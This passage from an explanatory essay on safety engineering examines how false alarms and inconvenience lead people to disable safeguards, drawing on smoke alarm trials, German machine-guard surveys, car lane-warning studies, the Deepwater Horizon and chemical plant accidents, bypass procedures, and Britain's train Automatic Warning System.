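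Mueller, Sidman and colleagues (2008) removed this doubt in *Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality*. They installed either an ionisation or a photoelectric alarm, chosen at random, in each of 761 low- to middle-income households in King County, Washington. After nine months, 20 percent of the ionisation alarms and 5 percent of the photoelectric alarms didn't work. The difference persisted at 15 months, when ionisation alarms were 2.7 times as likely to be missing or not working (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 4.1). For both types, this was usually because someone had disconnected or removed the battery. Education, smoking and the presence of young children or old people didn't affect the result.

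Because a fifth of the ionisation alarms were out of action, the working ones would have to detect about 19 percent more fires than working photoelectric alarms to give the same protection overall.

The trial is the closest thing to a direct test of whether false alarms lead people to disable a safeguard. But it randomized only the type of alarm, not the number of false alarms, and the types differ in other ways. A missing battery also doesn't prove that anyone was annoyed, since people take batteries out when they run down.

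### The Iowa trial and its follow-up

In a trial in rural Iowa, researchers offered each household one of four combinations of smoke alarm sensor (ionisation or photoelectric) and battery (ordinary carbon-zinc or lithium, which can last up to ten times longer). They fitted about three alarms in each home. Yang, Peek-Asa and colleagues (2008) reported in *Smoke Alarms by Type and Battery Life in Rural Households* that after a year, 12.3 percent of the ionisation alarms had given at least one false alarm, compared with 5.4 percent of the photoelectric ones. About the same share of each type still worked (91.4 percent of ionisation alarms and 93.5 percent of photoelectric ones), a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, ionisation alarms made up about half of the total but 82 percent of those with a disconnected battery, which is a sign of tampering.

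After three and a half years the gap had grown. Peek-Asa, Yang and colleagues (2010), in *Smoke Alarm and Battery Function 42 Months After Installation*, tested 1,898 alarms in 633 of the homes and found 78 percent of the ionisation alarms and 85 percent of the photoelectric alarms working. They also compared alarms according to whether the household had reported a false alarm:

| Type of alarm and battery | Not working, false alarm reported | Not working, none reported |
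|---|---|---|
| Ionisation, carbon-zinc | 21 of 59 (36%) | 107 of 410 (26%) |
| Ionisation, lithium | 16 of 46 (35%) | 57 of 405 (14%) |
| Photoelectric, carbon-zinc | 10 of 28 (36%) | 73 of 423 (17%) |
| Photoelectric, lithium | 3 of 30 (10%) | 56 of 497 (11%) |
| All | 50 of 163 (31%) | 293 of 1,735 (17%) |

Flat batteries can't easily explain the second row, because a lithium battery should have lasted the whole three and a half years. The photoelectric alarms with lithium batteries don't show this pattern, though only 30 of them had given a false alarm. A false alarm made it more likely that an alarm would be out of action, but in every row most of the alarms that had sounded falsely were still working.

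In *Do nuisance alarms decrease functionality of smoke alarms near the kitchen?*, Yang, Jones and colleagues studied the alarm nearest the stove in each of 628 homes from the same trial. About a quarter of the ionisation alarms had sounded falsely in the past year, twice the share of the photoelectric ones. Alarms reported to have sounded falsely had roughly half the odds of still working. When the researchers took these reports into account, the effect of alarm type on whether an alarm still worked shrank by a little over 15 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

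False alarms probably explain more than the small part this result suggests of why ionisation alarms end up out of action. The survey asked whether there had been any false alarm in the previous 12 months, so it counted a household with one false alarm the same as a household with fifty. It also missed the people most exasperated by false alarms. Someone who pulled the battery out in the first year, after a month of false alarms, would have had a silent alarm ever since, and would truthfully report no false alarms in the past year.

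The Iowa households also knew that a researcher would come to test the alarms. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, this may have raised the number that worked, because some people may have put a battery back before the visit.

### The London trial

The largest trial found the opposite. Rowland, DiGuiseppi and colleagues (2002), in *Prevalence of working smoke alarms in local authority inner city housing*, gave one of five kinds of alarm to each of 2,145 households on two London housing estates. Nearly half of the alarms weren't working 15 months later, and homes with ionisation alarms had more than twice the odds of having a working one as homes with photoelectric alarms. Ionisation alarms with a lithium battery and a pause button did best, with 66 percent still working, and photoelectric alarms with a zinc battery did worst, with 36 percent.

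It isn't clear why London differed from King County. Two of the three ionisation models had a pause button and neither of the photoelectric models did, so some households could silence a false alarm without taking out the battery. But Rowland and colleagues list only the sensor and the battery as the features that mattered. The London result is a reason not to assume that photoelectric alarms last longer everywhere. It is less informative about false alarms, because photoelectric alarms are a better choice for this purpose only if they sound falsely less often in the homes where people install them.

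Interviews with some of the same tenants suggest that false alarms did matter in London. For *Putting public health evidence into practice*, Roberts, Curtis and colleagues (2004) interviewed 58 adults, 48 of whom had received an alarm. Distress at false alarms was the main obstacle to keeping one in use, and a third of those with an alarm thought it very sensitive. An eight-year-old turned up the television when the alarm sounded. Three people took the battery out whenever they cooked, a temporary bypass like those plants use for maintenance.

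One mother's smoke alarm had hung in a high-ceilinged hallway for about eight months when it first sounded, because she had burnt something. Her three-year-old was screaming and she couldn't remember how to turn the alarm off, so she hit it with a nearby broom until it broke. Most engineers would be pleased with one false alarm in eight months, but she had no other way to stop this one.

These tenants thought their risk of fire was high and said they would recommend smoke alarms to others. Roberts and colleagues conclude that people who disabled an alarm were weighing their immediate wellbeing against a more distant danger. Only about one in five of the people the researchers approached agreed to take part, so the interviews are better evidence of why people disable alarms than of how many do.

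### Cheap alarms and expensive stops

Anyone who can reach a battery smoke alarm can silence it in seconds, and usually nobody outside the household will know. Alarms wired to the mains are harder to disable and seem to fail less often. In *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, a report from the American National Fire Protection Association, wired alarms operated in 94 percent of the fires large enough to set them off, compared with 81 percent for alarms that ran on batteries alone. Dead batteries explain part of this gap, and homes with wired alarms may differ in other ways, so the difficulty of disabling wired alarms can't explain all of it.

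Together, the smoke alarm trials are good evidence that false alarms cause some people to disable a safeguard when doing so is easy and private. We can't tell from them how a trained crew would behave when each false stop loses a day's production. Researchers can install oversensitive smoke alarms in people's homes because the false alarms are usually no more than a nuisance, but no refinery would let them add false trips at $100,000 each to find out when operators would use the bypass.

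A higher cost could push behaviour either way. It gives people a stronger reason to defeat the device than a London tenant had, but it also gives the owner a reason to pay for better sensors. A plant also has supervisors, written procedures and inspectors, which the tenant did not have.

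## What surveys and inspections show about disabled safeguards

German safety specialists estimate that workers defeat a large share of machine safeguards, even in supervised and inspected factories. The estimates come from two surveys by the country's statutory accident insurers, which also inspect the plants they insure.

### Two German surveys

Accident records rarely showed whether someone had defeated a safeguard, so researchers at what is now DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, considered counting defeated safeguards directly. They gave up the idea because the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 firms, and inspectors would have needed each firm's help to see the machines as workers normally ran them. The researchers used two questionnaires instead, and Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues published the results in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006).

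The general questionnaire, which went mainly to people on courses at the insurers' training centres in 2004, asked what share of the safeguards in metalworking firms had been defeated by workers. Of the 940 people who filled it in, about 65 percent were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were managers or had other jobs in the firms. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports an average answer of just under 37 percent, with 14 percent permanently defeated and 23 percent temporarily. Safety specialists employed by the firms gave a lower figure of a little under a third.

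Inspectors filled in the second, longer questionnaire when they found a defeated safeguard on a routine visit or when someone at the firm pointed one out. The resulting 202 cases help explain how and why people defeat safeguards, but they can't show how common the practice is. They also probably include too many obvious cases, because a missing guard is easier to spot than altered software.

The second survey ran from 2020 to 2022 and covered all industries. DGUV distributed 16 short questions at trade fairs and seminars, in journals and on social media. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports that 839 people answered, almost 70 percent of them safety professionals. On average, respondents estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2 percent of machines, temporarily on 17.2 percent and permanently on 10 percent.

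The second survey's lower figure doesn't necessarily show an improvement on 37 percent, because the first survey covered safeguards and the second covered machines. If a workshop has ten machines with four safeguards each, and workers defeat one safeguard on each of four machines, they have defeated 10 percent of the safeguards but affected 40 percent of the machines.

The surveys also covered different industries. In the later one, respondents from wood and metalworking firms put the share of affected machines at 39.6 percent, compared with 22.4 percent in the chemical industry. If machines have similar numbers of safeguards, the share of safeguards defeated can't be higher than the share of machines affected. So the share of safeguards defeated in metalworking may have fallen a lot since 2004 or hardly at all. Most of the later respondents (57.3 percent) thought fewer machines were affected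 than ten years before, and 18.5 percent thought more were.

Both headline figures are averages of respondents' estimates, and answers to the second survey varied widely. Anyone who saw the second questionnaire could answer it, so people who worried about defeated safeguards may have been more likely to take part. DGUV later wrote that the 2006 study had "revealed" that over a third of safeguards were bypassed, although nobody had counted them.

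If workers have permanently defeated roughly 14 percent of safeguards, the average probability of failure on demand is at least about 0.14, compared with the 0.01 designed for the single sensor in the earlier example.

### Safeguards that get in the way

In the later survey, 63.3 percent of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearing among the tasks for which workers most often defeat safeguards. A little over half named setting up, and a little over half named repair. In all these jobs a worker may need to watch the machine move at close range, but the interlock stops it as soon as the guard opens. Lüken and colleagues found that some machines had operating modes that nobody could use without defeating a safeguard.

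Workers defeat movable guards, such as interlocked doors, most often. In the survey, 45.4 percent of respondents said workers defeat them frequently or permanently, compared with 14.9 percent for devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone breaks a beam. DGUV says this is because people find light barriers less of a hindrance. Doors may also be easier to defeat. A door switch often works with a matching part called an actuator, and leaving a spare actuator in the switch makes the door appear closed. Some respondents said manufacturers had supplied a spare with the machine.

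In the first survey, 43 percent of the reasons given for defeating safeguards concerned time: working faster, pressure to perform or higher output. Most of these safeguards were working as their designers intended. The surveys therefore can't show how many safeguards people defeat because of false trips, and a factory that eliminated false trips would still have most of the problem the respondents described.

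The surveys show that people will defeat a safeguard to save time, and false trips also waste time. But the two kinds of delay probably lead to different kinds of bypass. A worker who knows that a guard will be in the way during a tool change can defeat it for ten minutes and then restore it. A false trip comes without warning, so anyone who wants to avoid it has to leave the safeguard off all the time. If that is right, false trips should add more to the 10 percent of machines with permanently defeated safeguards than to the 17.2 percent with temporarily defeated ones, though neither survey tested this.

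About half of the respondents (50.7 percent) said that a superior had been aware of a defeated safeguard, and only 16.9 percent were sure that none had. A supervisor who sees the spare actuator and says nothing removes the penalty that might have deterred the worker. The worker may also underestimate the danger. In the 202 cases, operators rated the added hazard lower than the inspectors did.

Respondents estimated that 33 percent of machines had defeated safeguards in firms where managers tolerated the practice, compared with 22.9 percent in firms where they did not. For permanent defeats, the estimates were 10.9 and 5.7 percent. DGUV concludes that managers have a huge influence. They probably have some, but the comparison makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is. DGUV inferred tolerance from whether a superior had known of a defeated safeguard, and superiors are more likely to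 notice one in a firm that has more of them. Small firms also had a larger share of affected machines than large firms (37.1 percent against 23.1 percent) and more superiors who knew, so firm size may explain some of the difference.

### A checklist of reasons to bypass

To prevent people from defeating a safeguard, engineers have to find out why they would do so while the design can still be changed. Designers consider these reasons when they follow ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards. After the first German survey, insurers and researchers produced an assessment matrix and an app for the same purpose, according to DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015).

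Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah developed a longer checklist based on the standard, and *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a trial of it at four companies. It works as follows:

1. A safety specialist lists the jobs people do on a machine and the safeguards that apply to each job.
2. For each safeguard, the specialist records whether people already bypass it, might be tempted to, or have no reason to.
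3. The specialist goes through 72 possible incentives and marks each as having no effect, a slight effect or a significant effect. They cover ergonomics, productivity, behaviour, the machine and its safeguards, and the company's attitude to safety.
4. A spreadsheet rates the probability of bypassing as high, significant, moderate or low, and the company deals with the highest ratings first.

The rating depends on the job as well as the machine. At a horticultural company, workers bypassed a conveyor's interlocked enclosure to clear jams, and the spreadsheet rated the probability of bypassing as high for that job. They left the interlock alone for weekly cleaning, and the rating was moderate. A company might respond to the high rating by adding a slow-speed mode that lets workers clear jams safely with the enclosure open.

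Across the four companies, the specialists found 20 combinations of job and safeguard in which people were already bypassing the safeguard. They marked convenience as an incentive in 18 of these, and in 17 they noted that the job couldn't be done with the safeguard in place. One of the 72 incentives is a safeguard so unreliable that its false alarms, trips and restarts disturb people's work, but the specialists didn't mark it for any safeguard, bypassed or not. These findings cover only 18 machines, many of them protected by simple guards and fences, so they are weak evidence about plants where sensors trip the whole process.

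The checklist also sorts existing problems better than it predicts new ones. A safeguard can receive one of the two highest ratings only if people already bypass it, so an engineer couldn't use the rating to find out whether doubling a trip's sensitivity would lead operators to disable it.

### Lane warnings and collision warnings in cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, sent observers to dealerships to check whether two safety systems were on when owners brought their cars in for service. One warns the driver when the car drifts out of its lane, and in some cars also steers it back. The other warns of a collision ahead and may apply the brakes. Checking the cars directly avoids the main weakness of a questionnaire, because it doesn't rely on owners to report their own habits.

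*Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (IIHS, 2017) reports that only 51 percent of 983 cars had the lane system switched on, while at least 90 percent had their other crash-avoidance systems on. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said that lane alerts can sound fairly often in ordinary driving when there is no imminent danger. For instance, changing lanes without signalling can set off an alert even on an empty road.

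Wiacek, Firey and Mynatt found a similar gap in data from the crash recorders of 150 Hondas in *EDR Reported Driver Usage of Crash Avoidance Systems for Honda Vehicles*. The recorders stored the settings from the seconds before a crash, so an owner couldn't have changed them for a visit to the dealer. However, cars without a working lane warning may crash more often, which would make them overrepresented in this sample.

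Cox, Reagan and Cicchino repeated the dealership inspections in 2023 and found that far more drivers were leaving the lane system on (*Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, 2024). The table shows the share of cars with each system on, counting a system as on if at least its warning was active. The collision figures for the two dealership studies come from IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024).

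| Cars checked | Lane system on | Collision system on |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS, nine makers, 2016 | 51% | 93% |
| Wiacek and colleagues, crashed Hondas, 2017–2021 | 49% | 99% |
| Cox and colleagues, six makers, 2023 | 87% | 96% |

False alerts may not explain all of the gap in the first two rows, because the lane systems were also easier to turn off. Drivers could turn off most of the lane systems in the 2016 study by pressing a button, which wasn't true of the collision systems. Volvo's lane system, the only one that drivers had to switch off through several steps in a menu, was on in 86 percent of cars. In 2023, systems controlled through a menu were 15 percent more likely to be on than those with a button, after Cox and colleagues allowed for the make, the car's age and other differences.

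How intrusive each alert is also matters. In 2016, lane warnings that vibrated the seat or steering wheel were on in 54 percent of cars, and those that beeped were on in 46 percent. Makers have since moved towards vibration, menus and systems that steer the car back into its lane, and Cox and colleagues think these changes help explain the rise to 87 percent. They didn't measure how often the systems gave false alerts, so the contribution of better sensors is unknown.

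Part of the rise also comes from the choice of cars. Mazdas and Volvos, whose owners mostly leave the lane system on, each made up about a third of the 2023 sample, and use ranged from 56 to 99 percent between makers. But use also increased among Fords, Hondas and Volvos taken separately, so sampling doesn't explain the whole rise. The collision figure for 2023 rests on only 293 cars, because the observers left out cars whose automatic braking could not be turned off or came back on at every start. Most of the makers in the study had made one of these changes. Cox and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2025, but the observations date from 2023.

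A safety system can be off without having annoyed anyone. Only 14 percent of the cars that could sound an alarm for speeding had it on. According to its manual, one Mazda model left the factory with speed warnings off, so many owners may never have turned them on. Owners who did turn the sound off may have done so to avoid correct warnings.

### What drivers say they do

More recent figures come from Australian insurers' surveys, which rely on what drivers say. Hines (2026), in *New IAG study*, reports that 60 percent of 2,024 drivers of cars with driver-assistance systems turn them off. Insurance Business' *IAG studies driver use of ADAS to improve safety* describes the same 60 percent as people who had disabled a feature at some point, which makes the figure hard to compare with the American inspections. It would include someone who turned off the lane system once on a narrow road and then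 restored it, while an observer at a dealership would find that system on.

Suncorp's *New AAMI Crash Index research* (2025) reports a much lower figure, with one in five of 2,007 drivers having turned a system off. The survey covered car drivers in general, including some whose cars may have had no such system. Among those who had turned one off, 45 percent named the lane system and 16 percent named automatic emergency braking, which fits the pattern at the American dealerships.

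When asked why, 69 percent of these drivers chose an answer that the insurer, AAMI, summarised as "annoying", "distracting" and "too sensitive". The answer's full wording combined a feature that kept beeping or flashing with one that beeped when the car wasn't close to hitting anything, so the figure doesn't separate drivers tired of false alerts from those tired of correct ones.

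## Disabled alarms and trips on rigs and in chemical plants

After a fatal accident, investigators can check people's reasons for switching off a safeguard in ways that a survey doesn't allow. They can question the crew under oath and compare the answers with manuals, audits and data. Sometimes they can also work out whether the missing safeguard made any difference.

Several official bodies investigated the loss of the Deepwater Horizon, a floating rig owned by Transocean that was drilling the Macondo well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. On the evening of 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst up the well and the gas exploded. Eleven of the 126 people on board died, and the rig sank two days later.

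### An alarm that depended on an officer

In July 2010 Mike Williams, chief electronics technician on the Deepwater Horizon, told a federal panel that the rig's general alarm, which should alert everyone on board, had been set to "inhibited" for about a year. According to WBUR's *Worker* (2010), he said the system still monitored for fire, explosive gas and toxic gas, but its sound and light alarms were off. When he asked why, he learned that the company didn't want false alarms waking people at 3 a.m. Williams thought a fully working system would probably have sounded before the explosion. PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010) adds that he had complained about the setting repeatedly and was suing Transocean when he testified.

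Transocean replied that the setting "was not a safety oversight or done as a matter of convenience". The World Socialist Web Site (2010) quotes this statement and calls it hardly believable. The company also cited an April inspection report and crew members who had heard alarms.

These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Konrad (2010) argues in *Critical Alarms* that the alarms were both monitored and inhibited. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* explains that an inhibited detector still shows an alarm on a bridge panel but doesn't set off the general alarm by itself. A crew might inhibit the detectors in a welding shop, where smoke is normal, or in cabins, where shower steam can set off a smoke sensor. People on the bridge could therefore have seen and heard gas alarms while people elsewhere on the rig heard nothing.

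Transocean later defended the arrangement. Dittrick (2011), in *Transocean criticizes USCG draft report on Deepwater Horizon*, quotes the company's argument that automatic general alarms "generate repeated false alarms", which lead to needless injuries and eventually to people not taking the alarm seriously. The company also said that the Coast Guard forbids automatic general alarms. The experiments on false alarms give the first argument some support. But a manual general alarm fails if the officer doesn't sound it, and HSE expects a person to miss about one alarm in ten.

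On the Deepwater Horizon, the officer on watch was supposed to sound the general alarm once two or more gas detectors had gone off, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011). She didn't sound it until the rig had exploded. "It was a lot to take in," she told investigators. About 20 gas alarms went off within minutes, and the first explosion came 30 seconds to a minute after the first alarm, according to the *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) by BOEMRE, then the U.S. offshore regulator.

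BOEMRE concluded that people in the pump room, where four of the dead were last seen, could probably have moved somewhere safer if very high gas readings in several compartments had set off the general alarm automatically. It called the inhibited alarm a possible contributing cause of the failed emergency response, but not of the blowout. Even this may overstate the effect of inhibiting the alarm, because by BOEMRE's timing those men would have had less than a minute between the alarm and the first explosion, and several compartments would have had to fill with gas before the alarm sounded.

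The Coast Guard gave more weight to what the inhibited detectors showed about the company. It listed bypassed alarms and shutdown devices, postponed maintenance and half-hearted drills as evidence of a poor safety culture. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) concentrates on management. Its six key issues include human factors, safety culture and corporate governance, but not alarms.

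The general alarm is one of the clearest cases in this section of people changing a safeguard and giving false alarms as the reason. Each false alarm would have disturbed the crew's sleep, and the setting was easy to change. But press accounts of the testimony don't include a count of false alarms, so we can't tell how often the crew lost sleep.

### The driller's panel and the engines

The hearings also uncovered a bypassed trip. The driller's cabin had a control panel for the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on the seabed that can close off a well. Air pressure inside the panel's enclosure was higher than outside, so that gas could not seep in and be ignited by a spark. If someone opened its doors and the pressure fell, a trip cut off the panel's power, and the crew had to clear the fault and restart the panel.

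The crew left this trip permanently bypassed to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. A witness told the Coast Guard panel that, according to a colleague, it had "been in bypass for five years" and "the entire fleet runs them in bypass". Most of these shutdowns would have been false trips, because an open door is harmless when no gas is present. Each one would also have disabled a panel that the crew might need to close the well, so there was a case for the bypass on grounds of safety as well as convenience. A better design might have sounded an alarm when the pressure fell and cut the power only if a detector also found gas.

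The Coast Guard could not establish whether gas reached this panel or what ignited the explosions, so the bypass may have made no difference. According to MarineLink, Transocean's investigation called ignition inevitable, and the National Academies' *Mobile Offshore Drilling Units* (2012) describes it as "all but inevitable" once so much gas had reached the rig in a light wind.

The engines are a different case because nobody had disabled anything. The rig had 27 flammable gas detectors. According to the National Academies, 13 of them triggered automatic responses, such as stopping fans and cutting power to the affected area, and the other 14 only raised an alarm on the panel. The detectors in the engine rooms' air intakes were in the second group, so someone had to decide whether to stop the engines, and nobody stopped them. The officer on watch had access to the shutdown controls but had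 no training in when to use them. The Coast Guard thought an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms.

Transocean told the Coast Guard that the engines were never meant to stop automatically. The rig was not anchored over the well and used engine-driven thrusters to stay in place. If a false trip had stopped the engines, the rig could have drifted, damaged the blowout preventer and caused a spill. The designers therefore fitted an alarm instead of a trip. The crew had no reason to bypass an alarm that could not stop the engines, but this design also left the rig without automatic protection when gas arrived.

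The National Academies recommended a compromise in which instruments would first warn the drillers that they were losing control of the well. If the drillers inhibited the warning or failed to deal with it in time, the rig would automatically sound the general alarm, close the well and disconnect from it. A crew could then cancel a false warning before it stopped anything. The length of the delay is difficult to choose. A two-minute delay after the first gas alarm would have been too long on the Deepwater Horizon. But according to BOEMRE, the crew noticed that the well was flowing about six minutes before the gas alarms, so a two-minute delay after a flow-based warning would still have left some time to act.

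### Interlocks that got in the way of a start-up

The Chemical Safety Board also investigated an explosion that killed two workers at the Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, in August 2008. Staff were restarting a unit that made methomyl, an insecticide, after a long shutdown in which the company had replaced the control system. One vessel destroyed leftover methomyl by heating it in solvent. The operators were supposed to heat clean solvent in the vessel first, so that the methomyl would break down as it arrived instead of building up. An interlock kept methomyl out until the vessel was hot enough.

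During the restart, the operators bypassed the interlock and fed in methomyl without first filling and heating the vessel as the procedure required. The methomyl built up and broke down in a runaway reaction, which burst the vessel. In its 2011 report, the board said the vessel's heater was too weak to reach the required temperature easily, so operators had become used to bypassing the interlock and letting heat from the reaction make up the difference. The board also found that the company had hurried the restart to resume production, before staff had finished checking the equipment.

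The vessel really was too cold, so this was not a false trip. The interlock was blocking the mistake that caused the explosion. The operators bypassed it because it kept them from doing a job they had to do with inadequate equipment, and pressure to produce made them less likely to stop and fix that equipment. A stronger heater might have helped, but not a more accurate temperature sensor.

The furnace fire at Rotterdam in 2017 had similar causes. The crew wanted to restart the unit and mistook a justified trip for a false one. At 8:29 they overrode it with a switch that had no time limit. If they had used the five-minute timed bypass that AIChE describes, it would have expired at about 8:34 and the trip would have shut off the burners again, roughly 50 minutes before the fire.

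A time limit, like an oversensitive trip, can lead operators to look for a way round it if they believe it will cut them off before they finish. Their belief may be wrong, as it was at Rotterdam. The refinery studied the timer only after the fire. An earlier study might have persuaded the operators that they had enough time, or shown that some start-ups needed seven minutes.

AIChE's *Don't Do This!* (2017), a collection of bad practices that experienced engineers had come across, describes another refinery, where a system automatically flooded the furnaces with steam whenever the flame went out or someone tripped the burners. Operators had closed the steam valves by hand, "ostensibly to prevent spurious activation" and to keep the furnaces running more of the time.

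The operators didn't know that the steam also protected the refinery from gas leaking elsewhere on the site. If a cloud of flammable vapour drifted towards a furnace, the steam would put out the burners and cool the hot brickwork before either could ignite it. Even after the engineers explained this, the operators refused to recommend reopening the valves. They said that if a cloud formed, they would walk into it and open the valves themselves. An operator had already done that once, and the vapour had not ignited. One of the engineers wrote to management, but as far as they knew the valves stayed shut.

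The steam system was easy to disable, and the people in charge knew about it. The later German machine survey found that superiors often knew too. An inspector who finds a bypass has little effect unless someone with authority orders it removed.

### How plants control necessary bypasses

Since plants can't do without bypasses altogether, they try to make each one short, visible and someone's responsibility. A typical procedure works like this:

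1. The person who wants the bypass applies for a permit. AIChE says that many companies require a review of the hazards and approval by an authorised person.
2. Before switching the trip off, the crew arrange substitute protection, such as a second sensor or a worker who watches the gauge and can stop the machine by hand.
3. The bypass has a time limit, which a timer can enforce.
4. The crew enter it in the unit's logbook and discuss it when they hand over to the next shift.
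5. Someone from outside the crew regularly compares the log with the actual state of the switches.

After the Deepwater Horizon accident, the National Academies proposed similar rules for rigs. A senior officer would have to approve any inhibited alarm, the rig's three most senior managers would periodically review the status of all alarms, and inspectors would check that they did.

The value of logs and audits lies mostly in finding bypasses that people have forgotten. A forgotten bypass has the same effect as a sensor that has failed without anyone noticing, so the DT/2 formula for hidden failures applies to it too. Suppose that workers forget to restore a particular trip once every ten years on average:

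| When someone notices | Average time without the trip | Added probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Next shift handover, within 12 hours | 6 hours | 0.00007 |
| Monthly audit | 15 days | 0.004 |
| Yearly test | 6 months | 0.05 |

The two-out-of-three system in the earlier example had a failure probability of 0.0018, including common-cause failures. A forgotten bypass adds little risk if the crew check their bypasses at each handover, but if it stays in place until the yearly test, it adds more than 25 times as much risk as all the sensor failures together.

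Substitute protection is harder to assess. A worker watching one gauge during a planned test may do well, because he knows what to look for and has little else to do. The officer on the Deepwater Horizon was in effect the substitute for an automatic general alarm, and she had to handle about 20 gas alarms at once, as well as telephone calls from the drill floor and the engine control room. A plant that bases its calculations on quiet tests will overestimate how well people replace a trip in an emergency.

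There are few good figures on how well these procedures work. The number of bypasses in a plant's log is not a reliable measure, because people who evade the procedure don't record their bypasses. The log at Rotterdam could have looked perfect while the crew were using the untimed switches. If it showed more bypasses after the refinery made those switches require a supervisor's key, the increase might only mean that people had begun to follow the rules.

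If the trip on the driller's panel of the Deepwater Horizon really was in bypass for five years, it stayed that way through repeated outside inspections. According to the Coast Guard, surveyors from the American Bureau of Shipping, which certifies ships and rigs, carried out 22 surveys on board in one year. The Coast Guard's own examinations in 2008 and 2009 identified no safety concerns.

An audit for BP in September 2009 did better, finding two gas detectors and seven fire detectors out of order. The fire and gas panel in the driller's cabin was also showing several faults and an override, and the driller and assistant driller on duty didn't know about them. Surveyors who come to check particular certificates may never look at a bypass switch, so the number of inspections is a poor guide to the chance that a bypass will be caught.

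### The bypasses missing from accident reports

Almost all bypasses end without an accident, and most of these leave no public record, so public records can give a misleading impression of bypassing. As a rough illustration, suppose 1,000 furnaces each face a real danger once every five years, or 200 dangers a year in total. Each furnace has a trip that misses 1 percent of dangers, and operators bypass it 5 percent of the time. Ten of the 200 dangers arise during a bypass and cause accidents, and the trips miss about two of the other 190.

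Investigators would therefore find a bypassed trip in ten accidents out of twelve, and rightly conclude that bypassing is dangerous. At any moment 95 percent of furnaces are protected, though a reader of the investigators' reports might conclude that most are not. If each bypass lasts an hour, operators bypass trips about 438,000 times a year, and only about one bypass in 44,000 ends in an accident.

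Accident reports can also mislead about why operators bypass interlocks. The accidents at Institute and Rotterdam both involved start-ups, when temperatures and flows are changing and danger is more likely. Suppose that half of all bypass hours come from operators tired of false trips during steady running and half from operators trying to get through a start-up, and that an accident is five times as likely in a bypassed hour of start-up as in one of steady running. Five out of every six accidents during a bypass would then happen at start-up. Someone who relied on accident reports would attribute a sixth of the bypassing to false trips, when the true share was half.

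This objection applies less to the bypassed trip on the driller's panel, because investigators found it without showing that it had contributed to the explosion. Such findings are closer to a random sample of how people normally run their equipment. If the whole fleet did run with the trip in bypass, dozens of crews may have done the same for years without appearing in any accident report. But the claim about the fleet is second-hand, and someone would have had to inspect rigs that had not exploded to confirm it.

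## Britain's Automatic Warning System and the Southall crash

When a British train approaches a signal, the Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounds a bell or a horn in the cab, and it brakes the train if the driver doesn't acknowledge the horn. Even when the equipment works properly, drivers can get so used to the horn that they cancel it without taking in the signal. A faulty unit can also brake the train for no reason, and the crew may then isolate it and drive on without any warning. A driver had isolated a faulty unit before the 1997 crash at Southall, in west London, which killed seven people.

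### From the track magnet to the brakes

On busy main lines a signal can usually show four things. Green means that the line is clear, two yellows that the next signal may be a single yellow, one yellow that the next may be red, and red that the train must stop. AWS reduces these to two sounds:

1. Shortly before the signal, the train passes over a permanent magnet between the rails, and a receiver under the train detects it.
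2. An electromagnet lies just beyond. If the signal is green, current flows through the electromagnet, the receiver detects it too, and a bell or chime sounds in the cab. The driver doesn't have to do anything.
3. If the signal shows yellow or red, no current flows. The receiver detects only the permanent magnet, and a horn sounds.
4. The driver presses and releases a button to cancel the horn. A round indicator on the desk, which drivers call the sunflower, then turns yellow and black as a reminder that the last sound was a horn.
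5. If the driver doesn't press the button in time, the brakes come on.

*Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), gives the warning system's timings for one locomotive. The driver has up to 2.7 seconds to acknowledge a warning by pressing a button, during which an express at 125 mph would travel about 150 metres. If he misses that limit, the brakes come on and stay on for at least 59 seconds after he acknowledges the warning. The rules also require him to stop the train and contact the signaller.

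Like the furnace valve, the electromagnet is fail-safe. If its wire breaks, the driver hears a horn at a green signal. This false warning does little harm, because he can see the signal and cancel the horn in less than a second. But if he misses a horn, the train stops and holds up any others behind it. He therefore has a strong incentive to press the button at once, whether or not he has understood the warning.

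### Cancelling by habit

McLeod, Walker and Mills explain in *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS* that engineers designed AWS for semaphore signals, which have mechanical arms, and only later used it widely with coloured lights. On a busy line, a train following closely behind another can pass yellow signals for miles. Each one sounds the horn, and a driver who is already going slowly enough only has to press the button. If a red signal follows twenty yellows, he hears the same horn and can silence it the same way.

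McLeod and colleagues quote the railway writer Adrian Vaughan on the version of the system that Britain adopted in the 1930s: "No-one ever thought that the driver would ignore the warning." They also cite the 1996 crash at Watford Junction, where a driver acknowledged two warnings but did not brake in time for a red signal.

Their study, for the industry's Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), included a survey of 277 drivers. Of these, 155 (56 percent) said they had cancelled an AWS warning "automatically" at least once. Most of the 155 had done so only a few times, but about a fifth of them (one in eight of all the drivers surveyed) did it at least once a month. The true figures are probably higher, because people are bad at remembering what they do without thinking.

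McLeod and colleagues also examined a small sample from a train's data recorder that included 11 horns. In seven cases the driver was already pressing the button when the horn began, probably because he had seen the magnet on the track ahead. In the other four he took 0.6 seconds on average to press it. He also pressed it once after a bell, which needs no response. He sped up after five of the horns and braked after three.

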